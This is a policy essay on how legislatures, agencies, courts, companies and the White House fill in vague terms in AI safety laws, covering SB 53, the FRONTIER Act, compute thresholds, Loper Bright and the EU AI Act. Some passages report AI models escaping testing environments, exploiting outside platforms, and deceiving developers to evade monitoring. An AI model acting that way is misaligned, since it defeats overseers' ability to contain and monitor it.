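Laws about money appear at both ends of the scale. The 25 laws with no discretion include tax cuts and increases in Social Security and the minimum wage, where Congress fixed both the amounts and who would receive or pay them. The twelve laws with the most discretion include two clean air laws from the 1960s and a 1970 law on water and environmental quality, but also several that mainly provide money. A 1961 appropriation for aid to Latin America scored 100 percent, and a 1965 law on health research buildings scored 93 percent. Congress seems to write exact laws when it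 gives money directly to large groups of voters, and to leave more discretion when officials have to choose among projects.

Airline safety is Epstein and O'Halloran's example of a subject that Congress should be glad to delegate. It requires expertise, and legislators get little credit for safe flights but face intense scrutiny after a crash. Congress and the president both want fewer accidents at a tolerable cost, and failures are easy to see. AI safety also requires expertise and brings legislators little credit for disasters that don't happen. However, officials and legislators disagree much more about how much caution AI needs, and a dangerous model may show no fault until someone misuses it. Ignorance and blame avoidance both predict that Congress will delegate airline safety, so the example can't distinguish between the two explanations.

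### Staff, time and distrust

A legislature may distrust an agency and still be unable to write a detailed law. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan argued that conflict with the executive produces detailed laws only when legislators have the capacity to write them. They tested this partly on state laws about Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes. They measured a law's detail by its word count and a legislature's professionalism by its members' pay. Their main result on conflict, as summarized in *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization* (Farhang, 2021), is that divided government leads to more detailed state laws.

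A legislature can also use open wording because it lacks the staff to draft precise rules, rather than to avoid blame. Two state legislatures might be equally worried about AI and equally suspicious of their governors, but only one might have staff who can turn a testing protocol into a statute. The other would have to use a word like "reasonable" or copy a neighboring state's bill.

### Why Congress writes more when courts enforce the law

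Uncertainty easily justifies delegating to an expert agency, but many AI duties would go to judges, who usually know less about AI than an agency would. Some scholars have a cynical explanation, which *Legislating for Litigation* calls the "courts as dumping grounds" view. In this view, when the public demands a law on a divisive subject, legislators pass a vague one and let judges make the unpopular choices. Courts attract less attention than agencies and seem more neutral, and a legislator can criticize a ruling while still claiming to respect the judge's independence.

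If this view is right, the parts of a law that rely on courts should be vaguer, especially when the subject is controversial. Sean Farhang's *Legislating for Litigation* tests this on 217 major regulatory laws from 1947 to 2008. It divides the laws into parts, each with its own duties and method of enforcement. The main analysis uses the 862 parts from laws with more than one part. It compares each part with others in the same law, so differences between laws in subject, date or political climate could not produce the result.

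Farhang found the opposite of what the dumping-ground view predicts. Parts of laws that did not provide for lawsuits averaged 788 words on what the law required or banned. Parts that both private parties and the government could enforce in court had about 744 more, after he controlled for factors such as the number of separate commands. Congress also gave these parts more than twice as much attention in committee hearings, measured by testimony, documents and legislators' questions.

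The difference grew with controversy, which Farhang measured by the share of hearing witnesses who opposed some part of the duties. At an average level of opposition, parts enforced by both kinds of lawsuit had 643 extra words. When opposition was one standard deviation higher, they had 1,156. Legislators apparently wrote more when they expected disputes over the law's meaning, instead of leaving those disputes to judges.

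His explanation is that legislators find courts hard to control. He cites the political scientist Mark Miller's interviews with 42 members of Congress and 35 senior staff. Ninety percent thought Congress has the final say in a conflict with an agency, but only 49 percent thought so about a conflict with the courts. One member said "you never negotiate with the courts". Similarly, 91 percent of respondents in the survey of drafters said ambiguity signals that agencies should fill a gap, while only 39 percent said this of courts. In the model's terms, a judge is an agent with less information and a bias that Congress can do little to correct, so Congress has more reason to write the rule itself.

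Congress may first write detailed duties for some other reason and then find them suitable for courts. To check this, Farhang looked at duties that Congress added to a part of the law that people could already enforce through lawsuits, so legislators knew about the lawsuits before they wrote the duties. These made up 45 percent of the parts with both kinds of lawsuit, and they were about as detailed as the others.

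Legislators who leave a law's enforcement to the courts can still ask an expert to write the details they don't understand. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 let borrowers sue lenders who failed to disclose the cost of credit. Congressional committees wanted to avoid creating a large enforcement agency, but they found the rules for calculating interest too technical to write themselves. They ordered the Federal Reserve Board, the US central bank, to write the rules and left borrowers to enforce them. Farhang found that Congress often combined lawsuits with agency rules in this way. When it relied heavily on lawsuits, it was also much more likely to order an agency to write rules on specific points.

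The study is strong evidence against the idea that Congress routinely leaves hard questions to courts. It is weaker evidence about AI. First, Farhang found no significant increase in detail where only the government could sue, and California's main AI safety law, *SB 53*, lets only the state's Attorney General seek penalties. That law passed in 2025 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Second, comparing parts of one law cannot show whether legislators kept the whole bill vague so that it would pass.

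### How the 10^26 threshold has aged

A fixed rule can soon become outdated when technology changes quickly, as the threshold of 10^26 operations shows. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported that no known model had crossed it. A month later, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* still placed 10^25 at the frontier and 10^26 above it. But Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power developers use, identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26.

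Two forecasts suggest how quickly the group will grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects the total computing power available for AI and divides it among models of different sizes, using patterns from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI extended current trends in the models it tracks.

| Date | Models above 10^26 operations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2 | Kumar and Manning |
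| Start of 2027 | About 30 (projection) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | 45 to 148 (forecast) | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2030 | More than 200 (projection) | Epoch AI |

The computing power behind the largest models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which means it grows tenfold in about 20 months. A threshold that catches only the most advanced model when a legislature votes will soon catch models well behind the leaders. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that by late November 2026 Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, estimated that leading models used roughly 10^27 operations. He was objecting to a proposed threshold of 10^25, which he said would burden smaller developers.

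The threshold can also come to cover too few models. Better data and more efficient training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, so a model below 10^26 may now do things that once required a model above it. Raising the number would exempt more of the models that lag behind, but it would also exempt some of the efficient ones.

In the model from the start of this section, faster change strengthens the case for delegation. Suppose shocks range from −6 to 6 instead of −3 to 3. The variance rises from 3 to 12, so the loss from a fixed rule quadruples. The loss from delegating to an agency with a bias of 2 stays at 4. Legislators who were right to write the rule themselves when the field changed slowly would now do better to delegate.

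Legislators could also write a formula that updates itself. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But a company's legal duties would depend on what its rivals had trained, which it might not know when it started its own training run.

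### California removes the power to update

A legislature worried that a number in a law will become outdated could let an agency change it. California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General use regulations to adjust which developers the law covered.

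Legislators then removed this power. A California Assembly committee analysis (2025) lists the change among several that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Others included dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Under the final law, the California Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, and legislators must pass another law to act on it.

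The department must consider whether companies can tell before training whether the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. These aims are reasonable, but they favor a simple number over a more accurate measure of danger.

Distrust explains the change better than ignorance or blame avoidance does. Opponents seem to have expected the Attorney General to move the threshold in ways they would dislike, which corresponds to a large bias in the model. Legislators who were simply unsure where to put the threshold should have kept an official who could move it. Those who wanted to avoid blame should also have left that power with the Attorney General, who would have answered for an unpopular threshold.

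The law might have met that objection by letting the Attorney General move the threshold only within a fixed range, such as 10^26 to 10^27 operations. Nothing in the committee's analysis suggests that legislators considered such a range, and opponents may have opposed giving any regulator power over the definition.

The European Union's AI Act allows the threshold to change without a new law but contains no formula for changing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that such thresholds are also weak because no government has an independent technical way to verify the computing power a developer reports.

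### Does anyone know enough to fill in the duty?

The model assumes that the agency sees the shock before it sets policy. If the agency knows no more than the legislature, delegation only adds the agency's bias. The agency sets the policy at *b* without seeing the shock, so the expected loss is *b*² + 3. With a bias of 1, the expected loss is 4, which is worse than under the fixed rule.

A real agency will know some things and not others. Suppose it learns the shock with probability *q* and otherwise has to guess. The expected loss becomes

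*b*² + 3 × (1 − *q*).

With a bias of 1, delegation beats the fixed rule only if the agency learns the shock more than a third of the time. With a bias of 2, delegation without a limit is worse than the fixed rule even if the agency always learns the shock. An agency's staff, its access to unreleased models and its power to demand documents all affect how often it learns the shock (*q*). The government's AI testing center has at most $10 million for 2026 and may have trouble keeping up with companies that spend far more on a single model.

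*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 relies on developers because they hold much of the relevant knowledge. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own methods for managing risk, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies some means of checking it. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that also use safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

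This approach risks bias. McCubbins argues in *Abdication or Delegation?* that whoever delegates loses out when three conditions all hold: the party given authority can act without prior consent, its interests conflict with the delegator's, and the delegator has no effective way to check or reverse its actions. A developer that writes its own framework meets the first condition and, because it earns money by releasing models, at least partly meets the second. The third depends on how well the state can check the developer's claims.

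McCubbins thinks legislators can often manage without mastering the technical details, because they can wait for affected groups to report problems, which takes less effort than looking for problems themselves. Parts of SB 53 could work this way, including incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services and protection for employees who report dangers. But this approach works best when the people at risk can see the problem. A patient can complain about a faulty medical device, while few members of the public would know that a developer had skipped a test for biological weapons.

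Suppose, with invented figures, that a company always sees the shock but wants tests 2 units weaker than the legislature does. The legislature's loss is 4 if the company chooses freely and 2.22 if the company must meet the best possible minimum standard. Delegating to an agency that has a bias of 1 and learns the shock half the time gives a loss of 2.5. Delegating to the company would therefore be slightly better, but only if the state can set and enforce the minimum.

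Reliance on industry can also shape laws that look exact. Epstein and O'Halloran recount that the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 set detailed tariff rates, but Congress largely left the industries themselves to develop the numbers. McCubbins describes how the Consumer Product Safety Commission had to use outside groups to write its safety rules but lacked the money to pay for the work, so only groups willing to bear the cost took part. An AI law that named forty tests might likewise list the ones that the largest developers already run.

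### Telling ignorance from blame avoidance

The same word, "reasonable", can come from a legislator who doesn't know the answer or from one who would rather not give it. Their other choices should differ:

| What to observe | If legislators lack knowledge | If they want to avoid blame |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions they leave open | Mostly technical ones | Also simple ones that would anger someone |
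| Who gets the decision | Whoever is best informed | Whoever will take the blame |
| What comes with the decision | Staff, data and the power to write rules | A broad task and few resources |
| What happens when the other party runs the agency | They allow less discretion | They allow as much or more |
| What happens when better evidence arrives | They make the duty more specific | They leave it open |

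None of these is decisive alone. A sponsor may want a well-funded agency but fail to persuade the committees that control spending. A simple question may stay open because drafters ran out of time. Some legislators may know exactly what they want and still prefer unclear wording. Wright (2010), in *Ambiguous Statutes and Judicial Deference To Federal Agencies*, built a model in which legislators can often get closer to the policy they want with an ambiguous law than with an explicit one. Wright also found that judges gain little by following their own policy preferences instead of deferring to the agency, as precedent required before *Loper Bright*.

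The last row of the table may be the easiest to check for AI, because evidence is arriving quickly. On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations for strengthening its law, after what the state described as dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The recommendations, summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards for all AI developers instead of the companies. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

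A legislature that had been waiting for evidence should do roughly this next, though so far only the governor's side has proposed it. If legislators specify what the baseline must cover, or name an informed body to write it and fund the staff, that would support the view that they left SB 53 open because they knew too little in 2025. If they require "appropriate" standards but give nobody the means to write them, that explanation will be less convincing.

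## Who writes the details in the United States

Before anyone can fine a developer for lacking "reasonable" or "acceptable" safeguards, someone has to decide what those words require. In the United States, that could be an agency, a judge, a private auditor, the White House or the developer itself. A cautious regulator would interpret the words much more strictly than a company in a hurry to release its next model, so legislators affect how strict the law is when they choose who interprets it.

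### How an agency writes a rule

Most federal rulemaking follows the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Anyone may comment on the agency's draft. The agency has to consider the comments and publish its reasons with the final rule, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. A company can challenge the rule in court, and the judge will cancel it if the agency acted arbitrarily, for example by ignoring a serious objection.

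Suppose a statute orders the Commerce Department to set "reasonable testing requirements" for AI models, and the department proposes 20 named tests. Companies might reply that three of them measure nothing useful, and biologists might ask for one more that checks whether a model helps people make viruses. If the department accepts both points, the final rule defines "reasonable" as 18 named tests that an engineer can check off.

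Agencies can hire specialists, the public sees the draft rule, and a later administration can revise the rule without a new act of Congress. The main worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. Writing a useful comment on a biological test takes money and technical staff, and AI companies have far more of both than the people a dangerous model could hurt. Rulemaking can also take a year or more, during which developers may release several new models.

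### Agencies help draft the laws they later interpret

Agencies also influence the details before a bill becomes law. Walker (2016), in *Legislating in the Shadows*, studied "technical drafting assistance", the confidential help agency officials give congressional staff who are writing a bill. He interviewed officials at about twenty agencies for more than 60 hours in total. Ten of the agencies, including the Commerce Department, let him name them. The participating agencies then answered an anonymous survey.

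A congressional staff member usually sends the agency draft wording before the bill is introduced. Officials reply with comments and edits, and both sides expect the exchange to stay private. Occasionally the staff member sends only a list of aims, and the agency writes the first draft. Officials told Walker that they answer nearly every request, whichever party it comes from, and that they had helped with nearly all the enacted bills that directly affect their agency.

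The White House budget office has to approve an agency's official position on a bill, but it doesn't review technical help. In practice the two overlap. Every survey respondent agreed, at least somewhat, that congressional staff often really want to know what the agency thinks of the policy. In Walker's earlier survey of more than 100 officials who write rules, 78 percent said their agency always or often had a technical role in drafting the statutes it administers, and 59 percent said it had a policy role.

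This help prevents mistakes, since an official who has applied a law for years will notice when a new definition contradicts an old one. It also lets an agency help write its own powers. An official who expects to need flexibility can suggest adding "as the Secretary determines appropriate", and the public will probably never learn who suggested it. Walker thought this was a reason for judges to defer less to agencies' readings of statutes.

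The officials in Walker's study were describing their own influence. Their answers show how often agencies comment, but not how much of their wording survives. Walker also found some disconnect between the officials who help with statutes and those who later write the rules, which would make it harder for an agency to plan its own powers.

### A testing center that cannot give orders

The federal office with the most technical knowledge of frontier models has no power to write rules for them. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological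 or chemical weapons. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards.

A developer can therefore refuse to hand over a model, or release it after a bad result. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. But no one in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

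The center has about $15 million to spend in 2026, made up of $10 million that Congress appropriated and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. IFP, a think tank, considers the center's budget too small for the work the administration has assigned it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that the center could use more resources and that testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop.

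Hiring experts also makes independence harder to ensure, because most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the center, and the White House removed him four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. A White House dispute with a company can thus make an official seem too close to that company, whether or not he would have favored it.

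The center has since lost some of its distance from the White House. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, and Sen. Ted Budd, a Republican, asked in a letter released by his office for publication to resume where possible. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By November, staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the center had no permanent leader.

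A House bill would give the center a permanent basis in law but no power to give developers orders. Under the text from the House Science Committee (2026), the commerce secretary "may", but is not required to, study whether to move the center and whether it needs more authority.

### Judges and unclear words

When a statute uses an unclear word and names no one to define it, a federal judge now has the final say. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading. The Supreme Court overruled the doctrine in June 2024 by six votes to two, in a case about a rule that made herring fishers pay for observers on their boats.

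The Supreme Court relied heavily in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". The same part of the act allows them to overturn an agency's policy choices only when these are arbitrary, and requires similar restraint about its findings of fact in formal proceedings. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that Congress would have written a comparable instruction about legal questions if it had wanted judges to defer on those too. Judges may still consult the agency's reading of a law, which is most useful if the agency reasoned carefully, adopted that reading soon after the law passed and has kept to it since.

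Explicit delegation survives because a judge who reads such a statute independently will conclude that Congress gave the choice to the agency. Roberts described three ways to do this:

- **Defining a term.** Nuclear operators must report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and the law tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation.
- **Filling in details.** Congress can set up a program and let an agency write the rules needed to run it.
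- **Flexible limits.** Congress can tell an agency to regulate where it finds this "appropriate" or "reasonable".

In each case the judge still checks that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned sensibly. An AI law could copy the nuclear example almost word for word by requiring "adequate safeguards, as defined by regulations of the Secretary". Without the reference to regulations, a court would decide what "adequate" means.

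Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. The *Loper Bright Relentless Summary* (2024), from Harvard's environmental law program EELP, treats it as part of a wider effort by the Court to limit agencies' power over health and safety. *After Chevron* (2024), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, warns against overstating its significance because agencies keep much of their discretion over policy and facts. The effect on AI will depend mostly on how Congress drafts legislation. Agency officials who help with a bill now have a strong reason to ask for an explicit delegation of authority, because they can no longer count on an implied one.

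Judges are more independent than regulators or company employees. They hear both sides and publish their reasons, and no developer can offer them a better job. However, they rarely know much about AI, and they can rule only on disputes that someone brings. A 2029 ruling on one company's tests might concern a model from 2026 and would give other developers only partial guidance. Voters also can't remove a federal judge whose idea of "reasonable" they dislike.

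### The FRONTIER Act

A bill from July 2026 divides these decisions among nearly every body that could make them. Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four other House members introduced it as H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to committee the same day. It develops the frontier safety part of their Great American AI Act draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the draft's definition of acceptable mitigation, which requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but changes many of the surrounding provisions.

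The bill has three tiers of coverage, and each includes the duties of the tiers below it. The money tests apply to a developer and its affiliates together over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an auditor every year to check that it did; register with the government |
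| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

The start-up in the earlier example, with $5 billion from investors and nothing yet on sale, would now have to publish a report on its model and disclose incidents. It would still be exempt from the framework and both kinds of audit, because the higher tiers require revenue as well as spending.

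A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This would protect smaller companies from a regulator who wants to cover everyone. But if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

**Who writes the rules.** The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations, using the public comment procedure:

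- minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks
- rules for licensing and supervising IVOs
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger new duties

The deadline is short. If the office spent 60 days on its proposals and gave the public 60 days to comment, it would have 60 days left to read the comments and finish all three. A delay would affect the duties differently. Large developers must publish their frameworks a year after enactment even if the minimum requirements aren't ready, in which case they might have only the bill's list of topics to follow. But very large developers don't have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for clients, so that duty would never begin if the office never licensed any.

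The bill sets exact dates for the duties but authorizes no money for this work. The June draft included $100 million a year for the testing center, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention. The Under Secretary could charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

**Who judges "acceptable".** As in the June draft, applicants for an IVO license propose their own tests and methods, but the Under Secretary, not the testing center's director, now approves them. The IVO still reports on a developer at least twice a year. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether this is enough.

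Private auditors can specialize, and different auditors can try different methods at once. But the developer chooses and presumably pays the IVO, so a strict one may lose its client. The bill discourages leniency by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But it also shields IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A suit could succeed only if the victim died or was seriously injured and the plaintiff proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a careless IVO would risk its license and reputation but would not owe damages.

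As in the June draft, a very large developer can be fined for failing to hire an auditor but not for having unacceptable safeguards. Whether the developer must follow the IVO's advice depends on regulations that the Under Secretary has yet to write. The list of punishable breaches also has a smaller gap that looks accidental. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports but omits the next one, which requires developers to keep audit records. The drafters probably miscounted, and unless Congress corrects the list, a judge may have to decide what to do about it.

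The commerce secretary, rather than the Under Secretary, could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the secretary or someone the secretary appoints would conduct it. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

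A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Until a final order was issued, no court could review a provisional order except on constitutional grounds. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer might lose 45 days of sales and never get ordinary court review.

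The trigger for these orders is also broader than the term "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of one of the listed disasters. Neither definition requires weighing the risk against the model's benefits. Under a literal reading, a model could pass an IVO's assessment because its benefits outweigh its risk and still qualify for suspension because the risk exists. The text leaves the use of this power largely to the secretary's judgment, though a secretary would probably reserve it for emergencies.

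Put together, the decisions fall as follows:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which developers the law covers | Congress, though the Under Secretary can raise the thresholds |
| What every framework must contain | Congress lists topics; the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements |
| How much risk triggers extra safeguards at a company | The developer, within those minimums |
| Which tests an IVO uses | The IVO proposes them; the Under Secretary approves them |
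| Whether a developer's safeguards are acceptable | The IVO |
| Whether to suspend a model | The commerce secretary |
| Whether a final suspension was lawful | A federal court |

*Loper Bright* would affect parts of the bill differently. The bill orders the Under Secretary to set criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model, so a court would normally respect those criteria if they were sensible. The bill does not specifically assign anyone to define "anticipated benefits". If a company argued that its own profits count, a judge would probably decide the question independently, although the government could reply that its general power to run the licensing system includes defining the term.

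The bill fixed one problem in the June draft. The "failure" of a safeguard no longer counts as a critical safety incident by itself, so developers wouldn't have to report every user who tricks a chatbot. They would instead have to report any harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true, and any model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows materially greater risk. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Peters, a sponsor, credited researchers and advocacy groups with improving the draft.

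### Companies that write their own rules

Three states already let developers write much of the detail. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lists ten topics that a large developer's published framework must cover, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights, and decides whether a model is ready for release. The company must describe its approach to each topic and then follow what it wrote, but the law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

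The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A judge would have interpreted this open standard. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with California's approach, which relies on a document that each company writes for itself.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
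|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | The company | The company |

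New York's new office can also write regulations, so it may eventually narrow what companies can put in their frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same general design. All three laws set some exact requirements but let each company decide how much safety is enough.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases any model with what it calls High capability, such as the ability to give novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The commitment was voluntary when OpenAI wrote it, but under SB 53 a large developer can be fined for breaking its published framework.

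But "sufficiently" is no more precise than "reasonable". OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, after advice from an internal safety group. The same framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish and explain the new version within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to make the change.

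Developers know their models best and can revise a framework within weeks when a new danger appears, so there are good reasons to let them go first. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that standards from practitioners adapt better than a government licensing system and are less likely to protect established companies from new rivals. But developers have an incentive to promise less, because a stricter promise costs them money and gives the state more to enforce. After a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped containment, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reports and a government that can investigate them. The three state laws require incident reports but let companies set most of the safety standard.

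The FRONTIER Act would replace much of this system. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names all three state laws as targets of the bill's preemption clause, which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. A state could argue that duties it enacted in 2025 aren't "new". The bill doesn't assign that question to an agency, so a judge would decide it.

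### The White House acts without a new law

Without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026, asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order explicitly creates no licensing or clearance requirement. Just Security points out that it could hardly have created one, since a president needs statutory authority to make companies get permission, and the order doesn't invoke any.

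Ten days later the administration used a different power, export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive. The Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the controls as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. A company that serves the public over the internet may have no quick way to screen out every foreign user, which would explain how an export rule could also cut off Americans. The models returned on July 1.

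On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. The company said it didn't want this to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary program had become, in effect, compulsory approval. OpenAI agreed to a request, while Anthropic was responding to a legal restriction, and that formal difference still matters. But OpenAI had good reason to agree, because it had just seen Anthropic lose two products.

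Speed is the best argument for executive action. No other body in this system could have taken a model off the market within days. If Fable 5 had been about to help someone attack a power grid, a 180-day rulemaking would have been too slow to prevent it. The president also answers to voters, and the government may have intelligence about threats that no company or judge has seen.

The drawback is that nobody outside the government can tell what standard it applied. The main export control statute, from 2018, exempts such decisions from public comment and from most ordinary court review. Transformer reports that the testing center seems to have examined the model days before it went offline, but that the center's findings had little influence. The outcome depended more on a struggle among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and David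 Sacks, the former AI adviser.

This makes it hard to rule out worse motives. The administration had already fought Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests, without direct proof, that the administration was punishing the company more than responding to a danger. Published criteria would have let outsiders compare Fable 5 with similar models that stayed on sale.

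The administration reportedly completed its voluntary testing framework in early August but had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had described the administration's approach as a "shadow AI policy", made through interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Companies outside these talks can't read the framework, whereas they could read a statute that imposes a duty of reasonable care.

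The FRONTIER Act, introduced three weeks after Anthropic's models returned, would restrict such actions. Its section on emergency orders would make those orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order and send every order to Congress within three days.

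The restriction depends on the reason the government gives. An official who said only that a model had to stay out of foreign hands, and didn't mention catastrophe, could argue that the clause doesn't apply and use export controls as before. The developer could sue and try to show that fear of catastrophe was a substantial part of the real motive, and a federal judge in Washington would decide.

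## Who writes the details in the EU, South Korea, Japan and Canada

Most of the explanations so far depend on American institutions, such as a Senate where contested bills need 60 votes and members of Congress who want credit for a factory back home. In Canada and Japan, by contrast, the cabinet usually writes the bills that pass and can normally count on its own party's votes. In the European Union, the European Commission proposes a law, and the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree on a text. If these lawmakers also leave open how much safety is enough, American institutions can't be the whole explanation.

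### "Judged to be acceptable"

The EU AI Act's longest list of duties applies to high-risk systems. Some are parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, and others are used for purposes listed in an annex, such as screening job applicants. Article 9 requires the provider, normally the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to manage the system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider has done enough when the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgment.

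In an invented example, a program for ranking job applications wrongly rejects 6 percent of qualified applicants over 55 and 4 percent of younger ones. The provider must reduce this gap through the program's design as far as "technically feasible", control the remaining risk where appropriate, and give employers the information they need. If retraining narrows the gap to 1 percentage point, the article does not settle whether that is acceptable. Paragraph 3 of the article also limits the duty to risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or technical information, so the provider can also dispute what is reasonable. The maximum fine is exact, at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

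EU negotiators argued mainly over how strict this duty should be. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which the final text softened to what is technically feasible. The article *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the proposal's approach unworkable. It supported amendments from the Parliament that would have introduced reasonableness and a weighing of costs and benefits, along with more guidance from regulators. As in California, where "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", critics of an open standard wanted a more workable one, which did not have to be numerical.

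### From a request to a presumption

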